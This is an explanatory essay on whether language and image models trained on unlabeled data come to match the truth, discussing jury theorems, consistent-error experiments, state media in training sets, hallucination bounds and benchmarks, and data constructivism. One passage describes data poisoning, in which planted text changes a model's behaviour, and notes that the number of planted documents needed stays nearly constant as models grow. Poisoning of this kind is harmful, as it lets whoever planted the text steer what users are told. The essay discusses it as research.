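Image models can learn human stereotypes even when nobody has attached words such as "nurse" or "criminal" to the photographs. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan tested two models trained on ImageNet photographs without the labels. They adapted the method Caliskan had used on word vectors so that it compared pictures instead of words. The models reproduced eight biases that psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects,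 but others concerned race and gender.

In a small test, Steed and Caliskan had one of the models complete images of faces cropped at the neck. It added a bikini or a low-cut top to 52.5 percent of the women, and a suit or other work clothes to 42.5 percent of the men.

ImageNet's labels still influence models trained without them, because the dataset's creators found the photographs by searching the web for category names. Developers also choose the training method, and Kirill Sirotkin and colleagues (2022) found that the number of biases in label-free models trained on ImageNet depended on the type of method. More accurate models didn't necessarily have more biases, so developers may be able to choose a less biased method without giving up much performance.

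Priya Goyal and colleagues at Meta reached a more favorable conclusion about label-free training in *Vision Models Are More Robust and Fair When Pretrained on Uncurated Images Without Supervision* (2022). They trained new versions of SEER on random Instagram images, without selecting for particular objects. These versions were better than models trained on ImageNet at recognizing household objects in photographs from different countries and income levels, and were less likely to attach harmful labels to pictures of people.

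The two findings are compatible. Steed and Caliskan showed that label-free models can have social biases, and Goyal and colleagues showed that theirs had fewer than the alternatives. We can't attribute the improvement to the lack of labels alone, because the Instagram pictures also came from many more places and the largest model had ten billion parameters.

An association test compares a model with human prejudice, while the household photographs test more directly whether it matches the world. A stove in a poor family's kitchen is a stove, whatever people associate with it. On that test, training on a broad sample of pictures worked better than training on a collection built around a list of categories. But even the "uncurated" sample reflected human choices, since users had decided what to photograph and post, and Meta had left out images from the European Union because of its privacy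 law.

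## When sources contradict each other, does training favor the true one?

A large training set is full of contradictions. One page dates a battle to 1745 and another to 1746, and no label marks the right one. A common argument is that a model trained on enough text would still come close to the truth, even if no one checked the pages. According to this argument, accurate writers agree because they describe the same world, while mistaken writers make different errors, which should cancel out.

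### Counting witnesses

The Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical version of this argument in 1785, as a theorem about juries. Each voter independently chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, and all have the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

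This is because two voters who join a group with an odd number of members can change the result only if the majority was ahead by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. That deciding vote was wrong with probability 1 − p, and both newcomers are right with probability p², so they correct a mistake with probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a correct decision with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is between one half and 1.

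The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| 101 sources answer a question | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | about 98% |
| Copies of five independent sources, each right 60% of the time | about 68% |
| Copies of one source that is right 60% of the time | 60% |
| Independent, each right 45% of the time | about 16% |

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the assumptions of independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. People usually become reliable on a subject by studying the same evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them.

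An ideal model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the sources, as with the 70 false and 30 true documents about bats. If 60 percent of the sources are right, it gives the true answer a probability of 0.6. The majority answer wins outright only when a program picks the model's most probable answer. With 101 independent sources, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, that answer would be right about 98 percent of the time.

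When a question has many possible answers, the true one can be the most common even if most sources are wrong. Suppose each of 101 independent sources is right 30 percent of the time, and the errors are spread evenly over seven wrong answers. Each wrong answer then comes from about 10 percent of the sources, and the right answer is the most common more than 99 percent of the time. But if all the mistaken sources give the same wrong answer, that answer will almost certainly be the most common.

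How independent web sources are depends on the question. Thousands of people have independently looked up the capital of Australia, and most got it right. For other questions, the pages mostly repeat each other. Removing exact copies, as the Olmo team did, doesn't make a rewritten press release an independent source.

News outlets also follow each other's choices. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimates that when a Russian outlet used a quotation after state-controlled media had used it, the earlier use was the cause in 24 percent of cases on average. The figure was about the same for the radio station Echo of Moscow, the study's example of an independent outlet. The quotations may be accurate, but outlets that take them from one another don't provide separate evidence.

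### Random slips and consistent rules

True and false statements on real web pages also differ in other ways, such as how well they are written, so it is hard to tell which difference a model is responding to. In experiments with conflicting documents, for example, models have followed the more formal text. To remove such clues, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

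In one version of the training set, the errors were random. In the other, all the errors in each type of problem came from a single false rule, as if a pupil had added one to every product.

Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution that his error program could have written for a problem, 12 on average, and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the wrong solutions]

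A model that only copied the frequencies in its training set would score 50 percent. The table shows the results, along with those of the test that researchers usually use, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one:

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Usual test, random errors | Share, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
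| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model favored the correct solution by nine percentage points more than its frequency in training would predict. The smallest model gave about a third of the probability to wrong solutions even in a related test with no false solutions in training, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they favored errors.

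When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, no model favored the correct solution. The scores were slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, which exaggerates a model's preference for the truth when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose an error can take ten forms, and a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.05 to each wrong one. The model doesn't favor the truth, since the wrong solutions together also get 0.5. But it gets a perfect score on the usual test because the correct solution is ten times as likely as each wrong one.

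This flaw also undermined Krestnikov's own explanation, that training favors whatever takes less space to store. A network can store the correct method once but has to memorize each random error separately, so it should give less probability to errors that follow a more complicated system. To test this, he drew the errors from several competing false rules instead of one. With two rules, the score on the usual test rose from 47 to 79 percent, which seemed to confirm the idea, but the share of probability hardly moved, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent.

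A second experiment used one false rule and varied the length of the table of numbers to store. Longer tables again raised the score against a single wrong solution but did not raise the share. Krestnikov withdrew the explanation, along with his earlier claims that the effect appears at every size and that consistent errors do better than chance because they are simpler.

The result seems to depend on whether a model can predict the error from the problem. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 54 to 57 percent when errors were random and about 50 percent when they followed a consistent rule. When a digit visible in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. Krestnikov can't tell whether these models had shifted toward the false system or had only become less sure of the correct answer. In the model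 for which he reports the comparison, with four training runs, the correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one the digit selected.

The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. The largest of the original models gave the correct solution a 55.6 percent share against this rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the result.

The models favored consistent errors much more often when those errors were more common. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models rated the false solution as more probable in 72 percent of pairs, and this rose to 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent of the solutions followed it. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a share of 36 percent, compared with the 20 percent it would have had if the models had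 copied the frequencies.

Models that wrote out their most probable solutions also did better when the errors in their training data were random. The 86-million-parameter model solved 53 percent of new problems after training with random errors and 36 percent after training with errors that followed a consistent rule. Even without any preference for the truth, the correct solution can be the most probable one because the wrong ones split the remaining probability, as in the jury with seven wrong answers.

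The result for consistent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov applied the same substitutions throughout half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models assigned a higher probability to the true paragraph than to the altered one in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those. His false systems also had an unusual advantage, because little in the training set conflicted with them except the correct solutions to the same problems. On the real web, a false system that put Paris in Japan would also contradict train timetables, weather reports and phone numbers. A larger model might use such conflicts to tell which system is false. Krestnikov found that a version with chained verification raised the score for consistent errors on the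 usual test, but he did not measure the share. The experiments show that the training loss doesn't favor truth as such, but not how often the rest of the text exposes a consistent falsehood.

### Widely held mistakes

Common misconceptions are a naturally occurring equivalent of a consistent false rule, because many people make the same mistake. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, although they did better on most other tasks. One would expect this if models that predict web text better also predict its mistakes better. However, the researchers had dropped many questions that the largest version of GPT-3 answered correctly, which weakens this evidence.

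The models in that study are now very old, and developers have since reduced such errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) credit post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 supports this. On TruthfulQA, the version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text was barely better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after training with human feedback. So most of the correction came from people's judgments about answers rather than from more unlabeled text.

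Today's misconceptions are easy to identify because someone has already corrected them, but text from the past contains errors that almost nobody had corrected yet. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained only on text from before certain dates, the earliest being 1913. Such models should inherit the shared errors of their time. For example, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A model that matched the geology books of 1940 would mostly describe the continents as fixed, and adding every other geology book from that year would make it more confident in that description.

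Those books also discussed the matching coastlines and fossils that Wegener used as evidence. A reader could have weighed that evidence and disagreed with the majority, but the loss rewards a model for predicting what the geologists wrote.

### Text from a single author

Governments can produce consistent text on a much larger scale than any individual. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 530,000 articles that Chinese newspapers had published from government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from an app that carries officially approved news. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, for long passages with the same wording as these articles.

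About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most would remain if a developer blocked those sites. Many of the matching documents repeat the same scripts, so they aren't millions of independent accounts. Censorship adds to the imbalance by removing writers who would have disagreed.

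To test the effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favorable answer about China's government than the original model in nearly 80 percent of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages or unscripted articles from state-controlled media also made the answers more favorable, but less so. The unscripted articles covered similar topics and dates to the scripted ones, so subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference.

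Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model with state media removed from its data, so Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese version as more favorable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time.

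Larger models showed a bigger difference. Another language model rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable in 69 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for the larger Claude Opus. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were 73 and 84 percent. The researchers also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favorable to the government in the local language than in English.

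The study measures how favorable the answers are, and a favorable answer can still be true. English-language text also has its own slants, and people who write in Chinese may view China more favorably for reasons unrelated to state control. The researchers acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone. Together, the studies make a good case that coordinated text changes what models write, and the experiment with Llama 2 shows directly that it can.

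Coordination can also help accurate information. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way. They expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of text on a subject, uses consistent phrases and writes in a language that few other sources use, conditions that don't depend on whether the text is true.

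In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants text where developers are likely to collect it, to change how a model behaves. Waight and colleagues think state media's influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, but they warn that governments now have a reason to seek it. A larger training set may not protect against planted text. Krestnikov cites research in which the number of planted documents needed for an attack stayed nearly constant as models grew.

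### Falsehoods from accurate text

A model can also produce false statements that nobody wrote. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that this should happen even if every sentence in the training set is true. Their proof applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from a rule.

Suppose a training set contains 100 million true statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. According to a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item from the same source will be new. So about 20 percent of further birthday statements from this source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training set.

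A model that matches its source has to state birthdays for people missing from its training set about as often as the source does. It has no information about these birthdays, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so almost all of these statements will be false. The model may well remember the birthdays of people mentioned once. Their number only indicates how many other people the training set has missed.

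Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Let s be the share of training statements about people mentioned once, and N the total number of statements. For birthdays, the model's error rate is then, with at least 99 percent probability, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the example, this is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 18 percent minus δ. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance of rain. Training on the usual loss keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

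The "must" in the first paper's title applies only under certain conditions. An ideal learner that matched an error-free source exactly would make no errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that this would take a prohibitive amount of data. A program that looks up answers in a reliable database and otherwise says "I don't know" would also make no errors, though it would be a poor model of text. There is also no statistical reason for errors on facts that the text repeats many times, or on arithmetic, which follows rules, so those errors must have another cause, such as limited capacity.

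More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items occurs only once, no matter how large the collection is. For example, a bigger web crawl includes more birthdays, but it also mentions more obscure people.

These errors match neither the world nor the written record. When a model invents a birthday, for example, the person was born on another day and nobody had written the false date down. The model has correctly learned how people write about birthdays, but it fills in the date without any evidence.

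### Do larger models guess less?

Post-training can teach a model to decline such questions. Other research has found signals inside models that partly indicate whether a statement is true, and this training can use them. But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers also have a reason to train models to guess. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

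One proposal is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and declining earns zero, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − 9(1 − p) points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.9, so a less certain model does better by declining.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is one test that does penalize wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with answers from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

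In the autumn of 2026, the largest and most capable models did not have the lowest hallucination rates, as they would if scale alone made models more truthful. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4 percent. The next lowest was 8 percent, for LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a much higher hallucination rate, although it answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score was 67. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, the model was wrong on 12 percent of the questions and declined or only partly answered the other 9 percent. That would make its hallucination rate about 57 percent.

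The rate makes models that get many answers right look somewhat worse than they are, because it ignores successful guesses. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. Eight will probably be right, and the other two will count toward its hallucination rate even though answering was reasonable. A small model can also get a low rate by declining to answer most questions. If it answered 10 percent of questions correctly and had a rate of 8 percent, it would be wrong on about 7 percent of all questions, not far below Claude Fable 5.2's 12 percent, but it would be useless for most of them.

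Scale and training on more text therefore seem to increase what a model knows, but they don't determine how it responds when it doesn't know. That can change quickly between versions. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a rate 38 percentage points lower for the next version. The 4 percent for Gemini 4 comes from a revised set of questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Size is unlikely to explain it either, since a model with 1.7 billion parameters has nearly as low a rate. It's more likely that Google changed how it trains the models to respond when they are unsure.

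## If all data embody human choices, can a model still be right about the world?

People decide what to write and photograph, developers decide which of that material to use, and companies decide how a model should respond when it is uncertain. Some scholars of science and media conclude that data can never simply show what the world is like, which seems to mean that a model can't be right about the world by learning from data alone. But most of these scholars make a weaker claim than their slogans suggest.

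### Raw data and jumbo shrimp

The best-known slogan comes from Geoffrey Bowker, who studies how scientists store and classify information. He wrote in *Memory Practices in the Sciences* (2005) that raw data is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea". Keith's *raw data should be carefully cooked*, a web page on metaphors in science, also quotes the less famous end of the sentence, that data "should be cooked with care". Cooking means everything people do to turn events into records. The advice to do it with care makes sense only if some ways of doing it are better than others.

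Lisa Gitelman's 2013 essay collection, *“Raw Data” Is an Oxymoron*, takes its title from Bowker. In the introduction, Gitelman and Virginia Jackson argue that interpretation starts before collection, because somebody has to decide what will count as data. The numbers from the tide gauge on the harbor pier depend on such decisions. The sea moves continuously, but engineers chose to record its height once an hour, measure from a particular zero mark and shield the gauge from individual waves.

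Gitelman and Jackson find the same pattern in early photography. A photographer chooses where to stand and what to leave out of the frame, yet William Henry Fox Talbot called his book about his photographic process *The Pencil of Nature*, as if light had drawn the pictures without an artist.

They don't conclude that data are fictions. They describe their title as "a friendly reminder" and write that the point of such criticism is not that objectivity is mythical. They compare "raw data" to "jumbo shrimp", another phrase that contradicts itself but still refers to something real.

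Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics Whitepaper*, apply the argument to the text that trains language models. Someone puts a thought into words for a particular purpose, at a particular time, and a developer then strips away that context and calls the result data. Mitrokhov (2024), in *Between world models and model worlds*, questions papers that describe large models as general simulators of the world, because the models' data are finite, historical and culturally specific.

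All data embody human choices, but that doesn't show which data are wrong. People chose what to put in both an atlas and a careless travel blog, but only the atlas correctly lists Canberra as the capital of Australia.

### Three claims in one slogan

"Data always encode social choices" can mean at least three things:

- People's choices decide which facts get into the record.
- People's choices make the record wrong or misleading about the things it covers.
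- There are no facts apart from people's choices.

A model could still be right about much of the world even if human choices select and distort its data. Selection would leave gaps in the model and distortion would introduce errors, but better data could help. It would be pointless to ask whether the model is right only if there were no facts apart from human choices.

In *The Theory/Data Thing*, Bowker (2014) makes a strong case that because every archive is finite, including one kind of data leaves out others. For example, an online shop that stores clicks and purchases represents each customer as a consumer with tastes and almost nothing else. The purchases happened, but the shop's data are a poor guide to the person, and recommendations based on them can lock customers into their past tastes.

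In the same essay, Bowker rejects the idea that there are no facts apart from choices. He notes that women in the United States consistently earn less than men for work of the same quality, and writes that such categories "represent a reality". He also writes that biologists argue about how to define a species but can still describe much of what animals and plants do as if species were real.

Plenty of evidence shows distortion, including the comparison of online pictures with the census and the measured effects of filters. In a medical example from Högberg and colleagues, some public collections of MRI scans had gone through undocumented processing that made the task artificially easy. When researchers applied a model to newly collected scans, its performance dropped by 47 percent.

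Evidence of this kind counts against the claim that there are no facts, because you can't show that a record is distorted without better information to compare it with. Anyone who says that online pictures make working women look too young relies on a fact about how old those women are.

According to Högberg and colleagues, the creator of a popular mushroom dataset took the labels from a field guide and put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class. Treating such mushrooms as poisonous is good advice for someone picking them. But a label doesn't change whether a species is harmful, so a model trained on the dataset may learn that some harmless species are poisonous, and the data no longer show which labels were only precautions.

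Högberg and colleagues come closest to saying that no facts are independent of human choices. They prefer the phrase "constructing sense" from data, because "making sense" suggests that "a ground truth exists independently" and that the task is to identify it correctly. They are right if "ground truth" means a reference dataset, since no table of labels exists until somebody draws it up. But their own examples from Mars suggest that a ground truth does exist independently if the term means the actual state of the world.

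### Terrain, craters and eclipses

One terrain classifier's accuracy rose from 74 to 92 percent when its developers replaced 14 classes with five. Merging classes tends to raise a score because confusing the merged classes no longer counts as a mistake. Suppose a model misclassifies 26 of 100 pixels, 18 of them because it confuses two kinds of sand ripple. If both kinds now belong to one class, 92 pixels count as correct, although the model hasn't learned anything.

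Scientists may even have learned more about Mars from the less accurate classifier. If all classes are equally common and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the model with 14 classes provides about 2.0 bits of information per pixel, and the model with five classes about 1.8. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) The real classes were probably not equally common, but the calculation shows why the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

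Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can call either set of classes the right one without knowing the purpose, which in this case was choosing a landing site for a rover. This is true, but both sets can be accurate, just as a person can live on a particular street and in a particular country. The two sets could show that there is no fact about the terrain only if they contradicted each other, with the same spot classed as solid rock in one and loose sand in the other. Even then, driving a rover over the spot would soon show which class was correct.

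The other example is a catalog of fresh impact craters. A crater counts as fresh only if there is a picture of the spot without the crater and a later one with it. Suppose a meteorite hit Mars in 2010 and the earliest known picture of the spot is from 2012. The crater would not qualify. If someone then found a picture of the unmarked ground from 2009, the crater would qualify, even though its age had not changed.

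Högberg and colleagues write that the catalog probably misses some "genuinely fresh" impacts. That phrase makes sense only if a crater has an age whether or not anyone photographed it. The example supports the claim that choices determine what gets recorded. It also shows how distortion can follow if a later user assumes that a crater with no earlier picture is old.

Realists often reply that selecting facts is not the same as inventing them. This is right about each crater in a catalog of new craters on Mars, but less reassuring about the catalog as a whole. New craters are easiest to spot in dusty regions, where the blast leaves a dark mark, so the catalog can misrepresent how common they are in different regions even if every entry is correct. A model that learned from the catalog where new craters occur would partly learn where they are visible.

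Another instrument can help confirm what images show. On December 24, 2021, NASA's InSight lander recorded a strong tremor on Mars. Pictures from orbit later revealed a new crater about 150 meters across, and daily weather images showed that it had appeared within the same 24 hours. A seismometer doesn't need an earlier picture of the ground, so it could confirm the date independently.

Independent methods can also correct written records. One essay in Gitelman's collection describes how astronomers have used ancient reports of solar eclipses to work out how the moon's motion has changed. They had to judge what a classical author had seen and whether he was embellishing. They also risked circular reasoning, because an astronomer might accept the reports that fitted a favored value and dismiss the others. Since 1969, scientists have been able to measure the moon's retreat from Earth directly,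 without interpreting ancient texts, by bouncing lasers off reflectors on its surface.

### How researchers decided what stands out in a photograph

The view that people create the truth a model learns is more convincing when the model has to reproduce human judgments. In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), Jaton follows three computer scientists who wanted a program to find the parts of a photograph that attract attention first.

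People disagree about which parts of a picture stand out, and for years this held the field back because nobody had a set of correct answers. In 2007, Tie Liu and colleagues got around the problem by looking only for the single most obvious object. They collected about 130,000 photographs and kept 20,840 that they thought contained one such object. Three people then drew a rectangle around the object in each picture, and Liu's team kept the roughly 13,000 pictures whose rectangles had at least 80 percent of their pixels in common. More than a third of the pictures didn't meet that standard, even though the team had selected them for having one obvious object.

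The three scientists Jaton observed wanted to handle messier pictures, with several objects and faces. They chose 800, of which 632 contained faces. At one meeting they discussed avoiding a basketball photo because the players were famous, which might draw attention for the wrong reason. Thirty paid workers then drew rectangles around whatever stood out. The scientists overlaid the rectangles to find the objects the workers agreed on, then spent a week tracing those objects by hand.

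Their program beat all its competitors on the new dataset, but a conference rejected the paper because they hadn't tested the program on any other. On the older datasets it would have lost to programs designed to find a single object. A year later, they submitted the same program and dataset to a smaller conference, this time presenting the dataset as the main contribution, and won an award.

Jaton concludes that, to a certain extent, "we get the algorithms of our ground truths". His account shows that no program was best overall, because the ranking depended on which question a dataset was built to answer. But the answer to each question still depends on people other than the researchers. For instance, someone could track viewers' eyes and find that a dataset is wrong about what viewers look at first.

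The scientists also thought some of their labels were more open to debate than others. One of them called the location of the salient object "a really fuzzy decision", but he said of a tree's outline, "Nobody will come and say 'No! The tree ends here!'" The dataset therefore combined opinions about what matters in a picture with edges that almost everyone would draw in the same place.

### Labels at the end of training

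A model that learns from unlabeled text has no human-labeled dataset to copy. But in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (2021), Jaton argues that developers still need one to prove that their model works. He looked at four award-winning papers on unsupervised image programs, and all four used human-labeled datasets to measure success. The programs could learn without the labels, so he calls this a practical requirement rather than a technical one. Their inventors could hardly have published without a score.

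He also cites a study by Anja Bechmann and Bowker, who used an unsupervised program to sort Facebook data into topics. They had to choose the number of topics, clean the data so that the groups would be meaningful, and interpret the groups by hand. Jaton puts the point more strongly in Issues in Science and Technology, where he calls generative AI "thoroughly dependent on ground truths".

Labels that are used only to test models supply very little of what a model knows. Suppose a company trains 20 models on unlabeled text and releases the one that scores best on a labeled test. Choosing one model out of 20 adds at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information from the labels, which is less than it takes to specify one random letter of the alphabet. Almost everything the released model has learned about Australia or the tides must therefore have come from the text. Over time, labeled tests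 can still have a large influence on which abilities improve, because developers make many such choices and tend to work on whatever the tests measure.

Jaton also defends bias, meaning the assumptions a learner brings to the data. He quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a learner without bias could only look up cases it had already stored, which agrees with the no-free-lunch theorem. Such a bias can be correct, like the assumption that neighboring harbors have similar weather.

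The tests and ratings that developers use don't all measure truth in the same sense. Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching what writers say in similar passages. People who rate a chatbot's answers may reward it for getting the facts right, for agreeing with what they already believe or for being useful. After the words "two plus two equals", "five" can be a good prediction if the passage is about George Orwell's *1984*, in which the ruling party can declare that the answer is five, but it is a bad answer to a child doing homework. Two plus two is four whichever standard developers choose, though their choice changes which answer the model gives.

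### Facts that people make

Some facts exist because of human choices. Canberra is the capital of Australia because politicians wanted a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, and no survey of the landscape could have revealed it. But a travel blog that names Sydney as the capital is still wrong, because the fact depends on what parliament decided, not on what a blogger writes or a model predicts.

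The harder cases are those in which a model's output changes the thing it is supposed to describe. *A world model* (Amoore, Campolo and colleagues, 2024) examines these cases. It contrasts classifiers, which learn to attach labels to inputs, with generative models, such as language models, which estimate the "underlying distribution" from which their training data supposedly came. Critics of a classifier can ask who chose the labels. A generative model has no labels to question, so the patterns it learns seem to belong to the data themselves. Governments can then present a decision based on those patterns as something they found, although people made the choices that led to it. Amoore and colleagues therefore see the underlying distribution as a way of governing as well as a statistical concept.

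One of their examples is a demonstration video by Palantir, a software company that works for armed forces and governments. A military operator asks a language model for three ways to target enemy equipment, and it offers an air strike, long-range artillery and a tactical team. Amoore and colleagues ask what kind of distribution would have led the model to suggest calming the situation or checking the evidence again. The operator had asked only for ways to attack, so the video doesn't show that the model would never suggest restraint. But it does illustrate the difference between facts and decisions. Whether the equipment is there is a matter of fact, but no record of past battles can determine whether to attack it.

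They also discuss a British government event in 2023 that invited developers to find ways to reduce the backlog of asylum applications with AI. The government had a database with thousands of hours of past interviews. Suppose officials had refused 70 of 100 applicants from some region, although 50 of the 100 would have been in danger at home. A model that fitted the past decisions perfectly would predict 70 refusals. It would correctly predict what officials decided, but would not reliably estimate how many applicants would have been in danger. If the government then let the model decide, next year's records would again show about 70 percent refusals, and the model would look accurate because it had produced the data used to check it.

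The argument is weaker when it moves from decisions to representations. Amoore and colleagues write that a model's internal space "constitutes the world of the model", and that language models may not be constrained by factual correspondence with the world. This fairly describes the training loss, which never compares a sentence with the world. But Othello-GPT learned to represent a board even though its training never compared its predictions with one. Only testing can show whether a representation matches the world, but Amoore and colleagues base their case on technical papers, product demonstrations and government plans.

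Because people choose what goes into a model's data, the data could have had a different distribution. The documents about bats had no natural distribution, since removing copies could change which answer about bats' eyesight was more common. But how well bats see does not depend on which documents are kept.

### Forecasts from weather nobody measured

A model can be right about the world even if its training data embody human choices. Weather models learn from data that people have processed more heavily than almost any other, yet their forecasts are often right, as anyone can check the next day.

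Even a single temperature reading involves a human choice. Weather services usually put thermometers in ventilated white boxes because direct sunlight heats the instrument and makes the air seem warmer than it is. People chose this method because it brings the reading closer to the actual air temperature, so the choices embodied in data can make the data more accurate.

Thermometers, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites leave large gaps in the weather record, especially over oceans and in earlier decades. Meteorologists fill them with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. The best-known one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It describes the whole atmosphere for every hour since 1940 on a grid with points about 31 kilometers apart, although nobody was taking measurements at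 most of those points.

To produce it, a computer makes a short forecast from the previous state of the atmosphere, compares the forecast with the new observations and corrects it. For a single temperature, the calculation is

corrected value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = f² / (f² + o²)

Here f is the forecast's typical error and o is the thermometer's. Suppose the forecast is 12 degrees with a typical error of 2 degrees, and the thermometer shows 15 with a typical error of 1. Then K is 4/5, and the corrected value is 12 + 0.8 × 3 = 14.4 degrees. If the two errors are independent, the corrected value has a typical error of about 0.9 degrees, smaller than either source's. The real system does something similar for the whole atmosphere at once, and uses physical equations so that each observation also adjusts the estimates for places without instruments.

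People have to estimate the two errors, so the result depends on their judgment. If they wrongly assumed both errors were equal, K would be 0.5 and the corrected value 13.5. But they can detect such mistakes, because if they trust the physical model too much, its next forecasts will tend to miss the new observations by more than they would have otherwise.

The sociologist Jaton mentions the painstaking work of collecting and standardizing weather data as another case of people constructing a ground truth. Another sociologist, Bowker, observes that much of climate science is arguably judged by how well it reproduces the past and predicts the future.

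In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. It received the state of the atmosphere at two times, six hours apart, and predicted the state six hours later. Nobody had to label the data, because it already contained the later state. In tests on weather from after the training period, GraphCast beat the European Centre's leading physical forecast on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures, covering different variables, heights and forecast lengths.

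One objection to this result is that GraphCast's developers scored it against ERA5, so an error in the reanalysis could affect both the forecast and the data used to check it. This would be like testing a model of the sinking pier on more readings from the same gauge.

Storms allow a check that doesn't depend on a reanalysis, because people on the coast can see where a storm lands. In September 2023, GraphCast predicted about nine days ahead that Hurricane Lee would come ashore in Nova Scotia. Traditional forecasts settled on Nova Scotia about six days ahead. One correct forecast could be luck, but weather services have compared many forecasts from models of this type with station readings and storm tracks, and the European Centre began using its own such model for daily forecasting in 2025.

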